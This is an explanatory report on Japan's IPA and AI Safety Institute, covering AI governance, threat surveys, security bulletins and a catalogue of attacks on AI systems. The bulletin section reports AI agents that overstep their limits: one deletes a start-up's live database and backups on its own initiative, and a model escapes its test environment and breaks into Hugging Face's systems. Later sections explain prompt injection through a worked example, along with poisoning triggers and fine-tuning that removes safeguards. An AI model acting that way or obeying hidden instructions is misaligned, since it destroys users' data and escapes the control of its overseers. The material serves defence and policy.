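# Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) and its work on AI security and generative AI guidance

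## What IPA is and where it stands in Japanese AI governance

The Information-technology Promotion Agency, Japan (IPA, 情報処理推進機構) is a public agency for information security and digital skills. It is an incorporated administrative agency, which means it carries out state tasks but is legally separate from the ministries. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency, which oversees the government's own computer systems, share jurisdiction over it (J-AISI, 2025). Since February 2024, IPA has housed the secretariat of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a cross-government body that studies how to evaluate the safety of AI systems. IPA runs surveys, trains people and publishes voluntary guidance, but it does not regulate AI.

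Several of its units deal with AI. The Security Center follows threats and issues an annual ranking and regular bulletins. At the Industrial Cyber Security Center of Excellence (ICSCoE), which trains security staff for industry, trainees wrote two handbooks for organisations that adopt generative AI. The Digital Infrastructure Center works on the quality of the data that AI systems learn from and process. IPA also sets Japan's national examinations for IT engineers, and here it has more leverage than a guideline gives it: since October 2024 the syllabus for every grade has included the uses of generative AI and its faults, such as wrong, biased or outdated output, as AISI (2025) records in a catalogue of its partners' work. (J-AISI signs its Japanese documents "AISI".)

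A few technical terms recur throughout this work. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to an input. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document store and adds what it finds to the model's input. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own to pursue a goal, for example by using other software. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model reads, to make it do something its operator did not intend.

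J-AISI treats AI security, meaning the protection of AI systems from attack, as one part of AI safety. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) bases its definition of AI safety on a human-centred idea of AI and includes safety and fairness, privacy, security against outside attack, and transparency. The risks include physical, psychological and economic harm. J-AISI's next annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), acknowledges that AI security still has no fixed definition. To clarify the term, the institute held four meetings with experts between February 2025 and January 2026, and eleven IT industry associations joined from the second meeting on.

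### The Japan AI Safety Institute

METI, the Cabinet Office and IPA jointly announced the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2024. Japan had led the G7's Hiroshima AI Process on rules for advanced AI the year before, and Britain and the United States already had similar institutes. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists three provisional tasks for the institute: researching standards for evaluating AI safety, developing evaluation methods, and cooperating with its counterparts abroad.

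Nine ministries and agencies took part at the launch, counting the Cabinet Secretariat. The ministries for health, agriculture and transport had joined by August 2025, bringing the total to twelve. A council under the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety. J-AISI's executive director chairs a steering committee that assesses the institute's projects. The secretariat inside IPA does the daily work in six teams, and many of its staff are on secondment from ministries and companies.

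IPA is also one of five public institutes that signed a partnership agreement with J-AISI in August 2024. The other four are research bodies, and the catalogue of partners' work lists different tasks for each institute. The National Institute of Informatics builds safety test sets for Japanese-language models and automates attacks on those models. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology develops standards and evaluation techniques, RIKEN studies the theory of reliable machine learning, and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology supplies training data and tools for checking a model's statements against the web. IPA contributes work on data quality, digital skills and surveys of AI security. Its expertise therefore lies in how organisations use and protect AI rather than in testing models.

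Akiko Murakami has directed J-AISI since its launch. Murakami worked at IBM Japan's research laboratory before joining the insurer Sompo Japan, and was still chief data officer of the Sompo group in August 2025. J-AISI had two deputies at that time. Suguru Nishimura came from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), and Kenji Hiramoto also headed IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center.

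At a seminar in July 2024, an audience member asked Hiramoto whether AI risks differ from ordinary computer risks. In the published questions and answers, *当日寄せられたご質問と回答* (平本, 2024), Hiramoto replied that they hardly differ. Many existing countermeasures carry over, though AI adds some technical problems of its own, such as whether a generated image can pass a face-recognition check. Hiramoto gave this overlap as one reason for placing the secretariat in IPA, which already had a Security Center whose surveys covered AI. Some of the agency's staff could work for both. This is a good argument for security, but a weaker one for fairness and the social effects of AI, which J-AISI's definition of safety also covers and which do not obviously belong in a computer-security centre.

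The institute has stayed small. Hiramoto (平本, 2024), in the lecture *AI 規制について*, put its staff at 25 or 26. J-AISI reported about 30 staff, including part-timers, in both January 2025 and March 2026. It estimated that the British institute had 200 and that the American institute and the EU's AI Office had 60 each. According to J-AISI's report for 2025, the Cabinet committed in December 2025 to roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately, but the March 2026 headcount did not yet reflect this.

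### Who issues the rules, and whom they bind

Japan's AI law, the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies (AI Promotion Act), was promulgated on 4 June 2025 and took full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) in *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*. The Act allows the state only to investigate, guide and advise, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). Under Article 13, the government has also issued a general guideline on the proper development and use of AI. The guideline relies on voluntary effort by companies and the public.

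Article 18 provides for an AI Basic Plan, the government's programme for AI policy. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and replaced it with a second on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). Most of the new plan concerns speeding up the adoption of AI agents and reducing dependence on particular vendors or countries, and it also includes measures to make AI more reliable. An AI Basic Plan commits ministries to a course of action but places no duties on companies.

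The central document for businesses is the AI Guidelines for Business, which METI and MIC publish together and which reached version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. The guidelines cover AI developers, who build models and systems; AI providers, who put them into products or services for others; and AI users, who use those products or services in their business. One company can hold more than one role. The definition of an AI agent is broad enough to include systems with only a degree of autonomy. The guidelines are voluntary. J-AISI runs the study group that revises the guidelines jointly with METI, so it helps write the text on which its own guides are based.

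The government's own use of AI is subject to binding rules. デジタル社会推進会議幹事会's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), numbered DS-920, sets out these rules for procuring and using generative AI. A committee of senior officials adopted the guideline on 12 June 2026. Each ministry must appoint a chief AI officer, who judges the risk of every planned use by three criteria: how much damage a faulty output could do in that line of work, who will use the system, and whether an official checks the output before anyone acts on it. In one worked example, a system that drafts and sends e-mail replies without an official reading them first counts as high-risk, even though only one ministry uses it.

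If an AI use is probably high-risk, the ministry reports it to an advisory board. The Digital Agency runs the board's secretariat, and J-AISI supplies members and takes part in the secretariat's work. The board recommends ways to reduce the risk, but the ministry's own chief AI officer makes the final decision on the risk level, so J-AISI has only an advisory role even in the one binding scheme.

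DS-920 has notable gaps. It exempts systems that handle state secrets or sensitive security information. AI agents are subject to its oversight arrangements, including the reporting of serious incidents, but not yet to its detailed requirements. The rules apply to suppliers only through their contracts with a ministry. The committee only "expects" incorporated administrative agencies to follow the guideline, so it does not bind IPA, which is one of those agencies and hosts the institute that advises on the rules.

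J-AISI's main contribution is its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, which explains to developers and providers what to examine in an AI system, who should examine it and when. J-AISI based the first edition, written in 2024, on the AI Guidelines for Business. Version 1.20 appeared on 7 July 2026, according to *アウトプット*, the institute's list of publications. The main criteria correspond to J-AISI's definition of AI safety, with data quality added, and the guide illustrates them with sample risks and test items. Use of the guide is voluntary. J-AISI acknowledged in its report for 2025 that companies needed expertise and trial and error to turn the guide into actual tests, which held back its adoption. In September 2025 it therefore released free evaluation software with sample data, and about ten companies have since joined a task force to improve the software.

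The Cabinet Office's one-page overview of the government's AI guidelines, *各府省庁等のガイドライン等* (内閣府), has seventeen numbered entries, including the AI Guidelines for Business, DS-920 and MIC's technical guideline on AI security. Judging by the titles, none appears to be an IPA or J-AISI document, although the overview does not name the issuers. The two bodies' work reaches official rules less directly. For example, an expert group at MIC used J-AISI's catalogue of attacks on AI systems as reference material, and Murakami served as deputy chair of the expert panel that did preparatory work for the AI Promotion Act.

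### Claude Mythos and the review of the law

In July 2024 Hiramoto told the seminar audience that J-AISI knew from the literature about risks such as a general-purpose AI running out of control, but was not yet acting on them because basic risk management came first. By March 2026, however, the institute planned to set up an environment for testing models as a third party and to use it to assess how people might misuse the most capable ones. It also planned to collect information on AI incidents and share it within government, as part of its response to AI-assisted cyberattacks. It had signed a cooperation agreement with the American developer Anthropic in October 2025.

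Anthropic's Claude Mythos then made the subject more urgent. In June 2026 the government published a draft of the second Basic Plan, which stressed the growing danger of cyberattacks that exploit AI. The government had models such as Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which drew on Jiji Press. The draft also promised closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers. On 10 July Prime Minister Takaichi named the misuse of high-performance AI for cyberattacks as a new risk, as recorded by the Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸, 2026) in *人工知能戦略本部*. She said the government would review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that it could evaluate such models itself, and would strengthen J-AISI's functions and organisation. This shifted the institute's emphasis from writing guides for companies towards helping the state evaluate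 particular models.

Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara repeated both instructions on 22 October, in a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office as *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (首相官邸, 2026), and put off the detailed work on AI governance until after the new year. But a Cabinet Office working group already presented a draft on 11 November. Under it, companies offering AI above a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the state, which could issue recommendations and then orders backed by penalties. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an outline that followed a week later. The outline covers models that could be used for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it would also apply to foreign companies. Companies would be penalised only for failing to report or defying an order,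 not simply for having inadequate safety measures.

### An adviser without powers

Hiramoto defended the present arrangement in 2024, arguing that officials can change non-binding guidelines quickly as the technology changes, while a binding statute takes very long to make. Each industry also already has a ministry that supervises it under existing law and can warn or sanction companies. J-AISI can collect cases from all industries and add new risks to its checklists. Hiramoto said explicitly that the institute was not meant to give companies instructions.

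The argument about speed is somewhat weaker now. The expert panel on AI law began work in August 2024, and the Act became law ten months later. METI and MIC took a year to update their guidelines from version 1.1 to version 1.2. Admittedly, a law with so few duties was easy to pass, and one with penalties may take longer. The argument about existing supervisors is stronger for a bank or hospital that uses AI than for the developer of a general-purpose model, whose product spans every ministry's field. The working group now wants to cover these developers.

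Some of the most concrete criticism comes from J-AISI itself. In its reports for 2024 and 2025, it described its governance as multi-layered and slow to react, because many bodies take part, each with its own rules for handling information. It also reported that civil-service pay made specialists hard to recruit. These are problems of a small, shared organisation, and enforcement powers would not fix them. A ministry that can order a developer to make a model safe still needs someone who can tell whether the developer has done so. In March 2026, J-AISI listed the ability to carry out evaluations itself among its future aims.

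## How IPA gauges AI threats: surveys, the annual ranking and the bulletins

Much of IPA's influence depends on telling organisations which threats deserve attention. To gauge AI threats, the agency has since 2024 interviewed experts, surveyed employees, polled a panel of security specialists and summarised the news. Only the employee survey measured conditions in Japanese workplaces.

### How American experts saw AI threats in 2024

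In January and February 2024, IPA's Security Center studied how specialists in the United States viewed the security threats from AI. The researchers reviewed more than 80 documents, identified ten as important and interviewed ten experts, according to IPA's *米国におけるAIの脅威の認知状況調査* (2024). The firm Next Peak prepared the underlying report. According to the profiles in IPA's *米国におけるAIの脅威・リスクの認知調査サマリ* (2024), most of the interviewees came from the security industry or government. Three had held top posts in security companies, two had worked for or advised the National Security Agency, and another had served for many years in the US military.

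IPA sorted the threats into five types and estimated when each risk would become serious and how great its impact would be.

| Type of threat | Within 2 years | In 3 to 5 years | In 5 to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cyberattacks strengthened by AI | Easier and faster phishing (high) | More capable ransomware gangs; stronger disruptive attacks (both high) | – |
| Disinformation | Election obstruction (medium to high); state campaigns abroad and at home (both medium) | Deepfake pornography and stock manipulation (medium) | – |
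| Failures of AI systems and attacks on them | Breakdowns and false output (medium to high); bias (medium) | Data poisoning (high) | – |
| National security | – | Espionage and mass surveillance (medium); terrorism (low) | Military uses of AI; an arms race with poorly tested systems (both high); bioterrorism (low) |
| Misuse of generative AI in business | Insecure code; legal risks and leaked secrets (both medium) | – | – |

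Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or money, is the only risk on the map that is both immediate and high-impact. The experts agreed that such deception and disinformation were the clear current threats, but they disagreed about much else. Some thought the worst danger from LLMs was insecure code, while others feared malware that defenders could not recognise. They also disagreed on whether AI would help amateur or professional attackers more. IPA found plenty of research on attacks against AI systems but no confirmed real attack. The main worry in that field was data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. IPA considered the risk from malicious prompts still hard to judge.

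Ten interviews and a literature review can show what informed people feared and where they disagreed, but not how likely a threat is. The map gives no probabilities, and its impact ratings are hard to interpret. For example, it rates bioterrorism low, even though a successful biological attack could kill a great many people. The rating probably reflects doubt that AI would help attackers much.

Some of the map's forecasts now look too late. It placed AI-strengthened ransomware, which locks a victim's data and demands payment, three to five years away. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack that an LLM had run from start to finish, according to IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2026年8月号* (2026). Sysdig inferred the model's role from the attacker's behaviour, such as a precise correction 31 seconds after a failed login, so the evidence is strong but not conclusive.

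IPA planned to present the results in late May 2024 to the bodies that take part in J-AISI. For the rest of that fiscal year, it proposed a second American study, on elections and US rules for AI, as well as research on Europe and Britain and meetings with Japanese experts.

### The workplace survey of March 2024

IPA surveyed people at Japanese organisations through a web questionnaire from 18 to 21 March 2024. The research company Asmarq first screened 4,941 people who worked for companies or public bodies. It found 1,114 whose organisation used AI, allowed staff to use it or planned to do so, and put the main questions to 1,000 of them. More than a quarter of the 1,114 belonged to organisations that only had plans, so IPA's *AI利用時のセキュリティ脅威・リスク調査* (2024) overstates the group's AI use when it describes them in one place as people who use AI at work.

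In the full sample, 16.2% said their organisation used or allowed AI, and another 6.3% said it intended to. Chat and translation services were the most common. Among the 1,000 people in the main survey, 60.4% considered AI a security threat to their organisation, with 27.1% calling it serious and 33.3% moderate. Three quarters said security measures mattered in deciding whether to adopt generative AI.

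Company rules lagged behind these concerns. In each of the ten areas of generative AI use that IPA asked about, including trade secrets, private use and staff training, fewer than 20% of respondents reported written rules. Including organisations that had settled on a policy but were still drafting the details brought the share to around 40%. For trade secrets, 17.4% reported written rules, while 17.6% said their employer left the matter to its employees. At larger organisations, 13.9% of respondents said their organisation had issued new security rules for generative AI, compared with 8.1% at small and medium-sized ones.

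IPA also asked the 3,827 employees whose organisations neither used AI nor planned to why they did not. About a quarter cited worries about security or safety, while roughly a third said their organisation did not use IT well enough to adopt AI, or had no AI expert.

The survey is good evidence of what employees knew and thought in the spring of 2024, but weaker evidence of what their employers had done. More than half of those screened were staff without a managerial title, and about a quarter of the main respondents answered "don't know" to each question about generative AI rules. Some of their organisations may have had rules that nobody had explained to them. The survey did not count attacks or losses. Its adoption figures date from an early stage of workplace AI and should not be treated as current estimates.

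### The 10 Major Security Threats

IPA's best-known threat assessment is the "10 Major Security Threats" (情報セキュリティ10大脅威), a list it has published every year since 2006. IPA picks candidates from the previous year's security incidents, and a selection panel votes on them, according to IPA's *情報セキュリティ10大脅威 2026 [組織編]* (2026). The panel has about 250 members, including researchers and corporate security staff, according to *IPA「情報セキュリティ10大脅威 2026」* (2026), a page by the security company Trend Micro that a panel member helped review. There are separate lists for individuals and organisations, and the organisations' list is ranked.

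IPA (2026) announced the latest lists on 29 January 2026. "Cyber risks surrounding the use of AI" (AIの利用をめぐるサイバーリスク) entered the organisations' list for the first time, in third place. Ransomware ranked first and attacks through suppliers and contractors ranked second, both for the fourth year running.

The new heading covers very different problems. IPA's *情報セキュリティ10大脅威 2026 解説書［組織編］* (2026), the booklet that explains the list, begins with shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI systems that their organisation has not approved. An employee who pastes an internal document into such a service may leak it without the employer knowing. People may also trust false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. Finally, AI helps attackers write convincing messages in languages they do not speak and raises the average technical standard of attacks.

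The booklet illustrates these risks with recent cases:

- An American AI company found that 77% of the users it studied pasted data into generative AI at work, and that 82% of those did so through accounts outside their organisation's control.
- A lawyer in Texas submitted a brief containing court decisions that did not exist, and said he had not known that generative AI could invent them.
- Japanese police arrested three secondary-school students in February 2025 on suspicion of using stolen passwords to take out mobile phone contracts. The students had written their program partly with generative AI.
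- In June 2025 the press reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which an attacker could have extracted a company's confidential data.

IPA's advice is for AI users as the AI Guidelines for Business define them, not for developers. It recommends that managers consider providing an approved AI service, so that employees have less reason to use their own, and that managers set rules for its use. More than one person should approve important decisions, since AI makes impersonation easier. Administrators should check network logs for unapproved services and require a second proof of identity at login. Employees should keep secrets out of prompts and check the AI's output.

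Much of this is ordinary security practice, and IPA defends that choice in a column in the booklet. It judged that most known cases were familiar attacks that AI had partly automated and sped up, apart from indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that an AI system fetches. IPA concluded that conventional defences still worked, but added that the situation could change within months.

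Panel members vote for the threats they think had a large effect on society, each from their own point of view, so third place does not mean that AI caused the third-largest number of incidents or the third-largest losses. IPA warns readers that the order shows neither the degree of danger nor the priority for countermeasures. For example, a company with an unpatched server should deal with that first, wherever software flaws rank.

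The AI heading may also have ranked high because it is broad. Panel members worried about leaks, invented facts or AI-assisted fraud could all vote for it. Some of these cases would also fit elsewhere on the list. The Copilot flaw, for example, is a software vulnerability, the category ranked fourth. The evidence in the booklet is also uneven. Its chapter on remote work cites four years of police statistics on how ransomware got into victims' systems, but the AI chapter has no comparable count of Japanese incidents. The vote is still a useful record of what about 250 informed people were worried about. AI's first appearance, at number three, means that concern about it had become widespread among them, and it gives security staff an argument to put to their managers.

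### The AI Security Bulletin

An annual list is poorly suited to a fast-moving subject. IPA also produces the AI Security Bulletin (AIセキュリティ短信), which summarises recent news about AI and security. On 2 April 2026 it released public editions of several issues, including *AIセキュリティ短信 2025年9月号* (2026) and *AIセキュリティ短信 2025年12月号* (2026). These were four-page digests covering a handful of topics each, but the August 2026 issue, dated 7 September, runs to 58 pages.

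IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2026年3月号* (2026) sorts the news under three headings taken from the government's Cybersecurity Strategy of 23 December 2025. "Security for AI" means protecting AI systems from attack. "AI for Security" means using AI for defence, for instance to find flaws in software. The third heading covers the response to attackers who use AI.

Real events do not always fit these divisions. IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2026年6月号* (2026) files one accident under Security for AI although no attacker was involved. In April 2026, an AI agent helping to write software at a start-up deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had run into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to resolve it by itself. It had access to a key with excessive permissions, and destructive commands did not require human confirmation. IPA concluded that such commands need human approval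 and that the surrounding infrastructure needs its own safeguards. Its sources were three press reports and a post on X.

The August issue added a fourth heading, AI safety, using the definition in J-AISI's evaluation guide. The heading lets IPA cover harm that begins with the AI system itself, and several of its items concern agents that acted without permission. In one, OpenAI disclosed that a model had escaped its isolated environment during an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

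According to the notice at the front of the August issue, IPA identifies the original source of each story and then prepares the bulletin's summary with the help of AI. Outside specialists assist with the editing and checking. IPA states in every issue that it does not guarantee the accuracy of the content, which follows the cited sources, and that it neither criticises nor recommends the products mentioned. Small errors get through. For example, a headline in the June issue calls OpenAI's Codex "Code", although the text below it has the correct name. Each item lists its sources, which are worth reading before acting on a summary.

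For the main trends in the August issue, IPA also labels the kind of evidence behind each example. The labels distinguish, for instance, official announcements from companies' statements about themselves, and observed attacks from laboratory demonstrations. These distinctions matter for claims about how quickly flaws are exploited. The security company CrowdStrike reported that in the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks it observed on flaws with published demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's release. IPA labels this a vendor's observation and notes CrowdStrike's view that the acceleration began before the most advanced AI models appeared. Anthropic reported that AI turned eight recently patched Firefox flaws into working attacks in about 12 hours, which IPA labels a company's own disclosure.

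Faster attacks leave organisations less time to install patches. IPA analyst Shuji Kawaguchi discussed this problem on 24 July 2026 at a Japan Network Security Association panel on handling software flaws in an "era of mass patches". Kawaguchi's slides (2026) use a new English name for the agency, Innovation Platform Agency, Japan, which keeps the initials IPA.

The bulletin is a better guide to new kinds of incident than to their frequency. The March issue has 26 items and the August issue 53, but IPA selects stories that attracted attention, and the issues cover periods of different lengths. Many of the reports come from companies that sell security products or AI models, and the bulletin omits attacks that victims don't disclose.

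## The guide to known attacks on AI systems

IPA's bulletin reports individual attacks as news, while *Securing AI Systems* (2025) explains how such attacks work in general. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, who all belong to both J-AISI and IPA, wrote the guide for readers such as security staff and policymakers who may have no special knowledge of AI security.

J-AISI first published the guide as a set of slides in March 2025. The June 2025 paper adds an explanation of each attack, and J-AISI released a Japanese translation on 9 February 2026, according to the institute's page on the guide. A second edition of the slides followed in late April 2026. It is undated in J-AISI's list of publications but appears between items dated 23 and 28 April.

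The authors collected attacks from existing catalogues, including those of the US standards institute NIST and the American research organisation MITRE, and added some from recent conference papers. They marked which part of a simplified AI system each attack targets, grouped similar attacks and linked them to their effects. They drafted part of the text with ChatGPT and Gemini, and say they checked all of it.

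The guide assumes that an organisation already has ordinary security, such as protection against network intrusion. It therefore does not cover breaking into a server to copy a model, which does not interfere with how the model learns or answers.

### From training data to connected systems

Kiribuchi and colleagues divide an AI system into a training environment and an operation environment. In the training environment, developers collect data and train a model on it. They often then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. In the operation environment, an application takes input from people, sensors or other software and passes it to the model. The application may also retrieve information from company documents stored in the system or from outside sources such as web pages. Plugins connect the application to other systems, and its output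 can go to a person, a program or a machine. Data from operation may return to the training environment, so a malicious input can affect later versions of the model.

The letters in the table's last column stand for the three standard security properties. Confidentiality (C) means only authorised people can see information. Integrity (I) means data and systems stay correct and unaltered, and availability (A) means they work when people need them.

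| Type of attack | What the attacker does | Part attacked | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Model extraction | Reconstructs a model by questioning it many times | Model, through its input and output | Leaked model (C) |
| B. Training data-related information gathering | Infers what the training data contained | Model, through its answers or internal values | Leaked training data (C) |
| C. Model poisoning | Tampers with a model or its training program | Training program or model | Leaked training data (C); false explanations (I); wasted computing (A) |
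| D. Data poisoning | Plants harmful examples in the training data | Training data | Wrong output (I); leaked training data (C) |
| E. Evasion | Alters an input slightly so that the model misjudges it | Input | Wrong output or false explanations (I) |
| F. Energy-latency | Sends inputs that need unusually heavy computing | Input | Slow or failed service (A) |
| G. Prompt stealing | Works out a prompt from the result, such as an image | Output | Leaked prompt (C) |
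| H. Prompt injection | Puts malicious instructions in text that the model reads | Input, stored documents or outside sources | Leaked data (C); bypassed safeguards or compromised system (I); corrupted data (I, A) |
| I. Code injection | Hides a program in a model file | Model file | Compromised system (I) |
| J. Adversarial fine-tuning | Retrains a model to undo its safeguards | Trained model | Bypassed safeguards (I); leaked training data (C) |
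| K. Rowhammer | Disturbs memory chips so that stored values change | Memory that holds the model | Wrong output (I); leaked model (C) |

Several of these attacks happen before an organisation uses the model. In one form of data poisoning, the attacker builds a trigger into the model, which behaves normally until an input contains that trigger. In code injection, the attacker uploads a model with a hidden program to a public library, and the program runs when someone loads the file. Some file formats allow this by design, so the guide recommends formats that cannot contain programs.

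Other attacks need only access to the finished model. Type B includes membership inference, in which the attacker tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. Models tend to respond differently to data they have already seen. The attacker uses imitation models to learn what this difference looks like, then looks for it in the target. If the model was trained on records of loan defaults, confirming that someone's record was among them reveals that the person defaulted. Evasion attacks alter the input to make the model misclassify it. In a well-known experiment, researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and the model identified the animal as a gibbon.

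### Linking attacks to harm

The guide lists eleven kinds of harm separately from the eleven types of attack. Five are breaches of confidentiality: leaks of the model, its training data, the application's settings, users' input and the organisation's internal data. Wrong output, false explanations, bypassed safeguards and a compromised system are failures of integrity. Wasted computing reduces availability, and the Japanese translation marks corrupted internal data as harm to both integrity and availability. The guide singles out system compromise because an attacker who controls a system can go on to damage all three properties.

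Listing methods separately from harms avoids repetition, because one method can do several kinds of harm. Prompt injection alone leads to six of the eleven kinds. NIST, which sorts attacks partly by the attacker's aim, lists model poisoning under three numbers in its catalogue. People often use "jailbreak" to mean prompt injection, but Kiribuchi and colleagues prefer "prompt injection" as the name for the method because "jailbreak" describes one possible result, a model that ignores its safeguards.

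A lookup table shows which attacks could cause a given harm, but it is incomplete. For leaked training data, it lists only type B, while the paper's more detailed table also includes types C, D and J. Anyone planning a test should check both tables.

### What the second edition changed

J-AISI reviewed papers from four major security conferences held in 2025 and added 64 of them to the second edition of its slides, *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026). The slides now cover twelve types of attack, labelled A to L. J-AISI groups them by whether the attacker targets the training, the model itself, its input or its output.

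In knowledge poisoning, the new type L, an attacker plants material in a document store so that a RAG system gives wrong answers. False content can be enough, even without instructions. J-AISI counts data reconstruction as a second addition, but it is a subtype of B that the June 2025 paper already covered.

Three types have new, broader names. Type B now includes attempts to find out what is in the documents a system consults, as well as in its training data. Type J includes other ways of altering a trained model, such as removing parts of it. Rowhammer is now grouped with other "side-channel" attacks, which exploit the hardware a model runs on. The list of harms has grown from eleven to fifteen, with the addition of leaked output, abandoned tasks, unwarranted refusals and a failure to delete training data from a model.

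The slides explain each attack in a sentence or two with a diagram. Readers who want to know how an attack works still need the older paper, but its attack names and numbering no longer fully match those in the slides.

### A hidden instruction in a company document

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker enters malicious instructions as a user, and indirect when the attacker puts them in a web page, e-mail or stored file that the system reads.

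Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that uses RAG to answer questions from internal documents. An attacker gets a document with hidden instructions into the document store, perhaps as a file from a supplier. When an employee later asks an ordinary question, the search finds the attacker's document along with several genuine ones, and the application passes them all to the model with the question. Because an LLM cannot reliably distinguish reference material from instructions, it may follow the hidden text and put confidential data in its answer.

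The data has leaked if the employee was not entitled to see it. It can also leave the company if the answer makes the employee's browser contact a server the attacker controls. In the guide's terms, this is a type H attack that leaks internal data and so breaches confidentiality. The employee has done nothing wrong and may not notice anything.

### Who has to defend the assistant

Kiribuchi and colleagues list defences against each attack but do not systematically assign them to developers or providers. MIC does this in its technical guideline, *AIのセキュリティ確保のための技術的対策に係るガイドライン* (総務省, 2026), published on 27 March 2026 after a public consultation (MIC, *Results of the public comment solicitation*, 2026). The guideline concentrates on prompt injection and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system, because an attacker can carry out both just by entering prompts. One of its two worked cases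 is an internal assistant like the one above, built on an outside supplier's model.

The developer's task is to train the model to resist attacks by teaching it safety standards and which instructions take priority. The operator's standing instructions should override anything in a user's question or a retrieved document.

MIC gives the provider five tasks:

- write standing instructions that set limits for the model, and keep passwords and similar secrets out of them
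- check users' prompts for malicious instructions
- check retrieved documents for the same, and mark them clearly as reference material
- check answers for information that should not leave the system
- restrict what the assistant can read and do.

All of these defences have weaknesses. A skilled attacker may get past a developer's safety training by phrasing requests more cleverly than ordinary users do. According to the guideline's annex, a list of forbidden words works quickly but can miss new attacks. A second LLM that checks the text can make mistakes and may slow the system down, so MIC advises using both methods.

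Access rights are the strongest protection in the example because they work even if the model follows the hidden instructions. If the search returns only documents that the employee may open, the assistant cannot reveal anyone else's files. But the employee's own confidential files could still leak through the browser. The annex suggests asking the user for permission before the browser connects to an outside server, and describes this as effective to some extent. Limiting who can add files to the store also makes the attack harder to start.

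MIC acknowledges that these measures cannot remove the threat even when combined, and recommends red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The National Institute of Informatics used an online game to collect about 58,000 attempts to attack LLMs, of which 8,911 (roughly 15%) succeeded. The rate for a real product would depend on its defences and on who attacks it.

The guideline also does not settle who is liable after a leak, but it does give organisations one legal incentive to defend their systems. In MIC's view, data that leaks from a well-defended system can still meet the secrecy management requirement, one of three conditions for trade secret protection.

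### How useful the list is

For non-specialists, the guide is most useful for giving them a common vocabulary and showing them where to look for risks. A manager who has read it can ask a supplier where the training data came from, whether the model file can contain a program and which documents the assistant can open. According to J-AISI's notice on the second edition, security teams can also use the guide's links between attacks and harms to write red-teaming scenarios.

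The guide does not rank attacks by likelihood or severity. It lists prompt injection and Rowhammer as equals, although prompt injection requires only a text box and Rowhammer requires access to physical memory. The paper's detailed table lists what each attack requires, which is the best available indication of its difficulty. But most of the evidence comes from researchers' experiments, which can prove that an attack is possible without showing that criminals use it. The paper also explains prompt injection more briefly than prompt stealing, a much narrower threat.

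新経済連盟 (2026), a business association, commented on MIC's draft and asked the ministry to explain more clearly why it had chosen two attacks when J-AISI's document covered all the AI-specific ones. This overstates J-AISI's coverage, since Kiribuchi and colleagues expressly do not claim to be complete. MIC's choice is also easy to defend, because a company with limited time needs to know which attacks to deal with first, and ease of attack is a sensible criterion. MIC adds that each organisation should also consider how much damage an attack would do.

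The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), an international security organisation, publishes a list of the ten weaknesses it considers most critical in LLM applications. The 2025 version includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and insecure suppliers. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise the list as clear and practical but note that it gives little detail about attackers' methods and mainly concerns LLMs. Their own guide also covers other systems, such as image recognition. OWASP's list mixes methods with results. For instance, prompt injection often leads to disclosure of sensitive information, yet the two are listed as separate weaknesses. The list is still the better starting point for a company that only wants to secure a chatbot, while the guide is more useful to one that trains its own models or uses AI to interpret images. The guide has tables that match its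 attacks to NIST's and MITRE's catalogues, but none for OWASP's list.

The guide's largest gap is its coverage of AI agents. Its simplified system includes plugins and connected machines, so it can describe an agent that reads a malicious web page and then misuses another program. The second edition also cites research on prompts that copy themselves from one AI system to another. But neither edition has a separate category for attacks on agents or examines how an early deception can affect a long series of later actions. The guide also does not cover accidents, such as the coding agent's deletion of a start-up's database.

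MIC's guideline does not fill this gap. It excludes agents because the technology is changing too fast for the ministry to settle on a list of threats and defences. The expert group that prepared the draft instead summarised a separate OWASP document on agents in its report, *AIセキュリティ分科会取りまとめ* (2025). 新経済連盟 objected that the draft seemed to postpone the subject, although companies were already considering the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. It asked for guidance on such technologies as early as possible, and for regular updates. MIC replied to the request for updates that it would follow new threats and respond as necessary, but it gave no date.

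## Guidance for organisations that adopt generative AI

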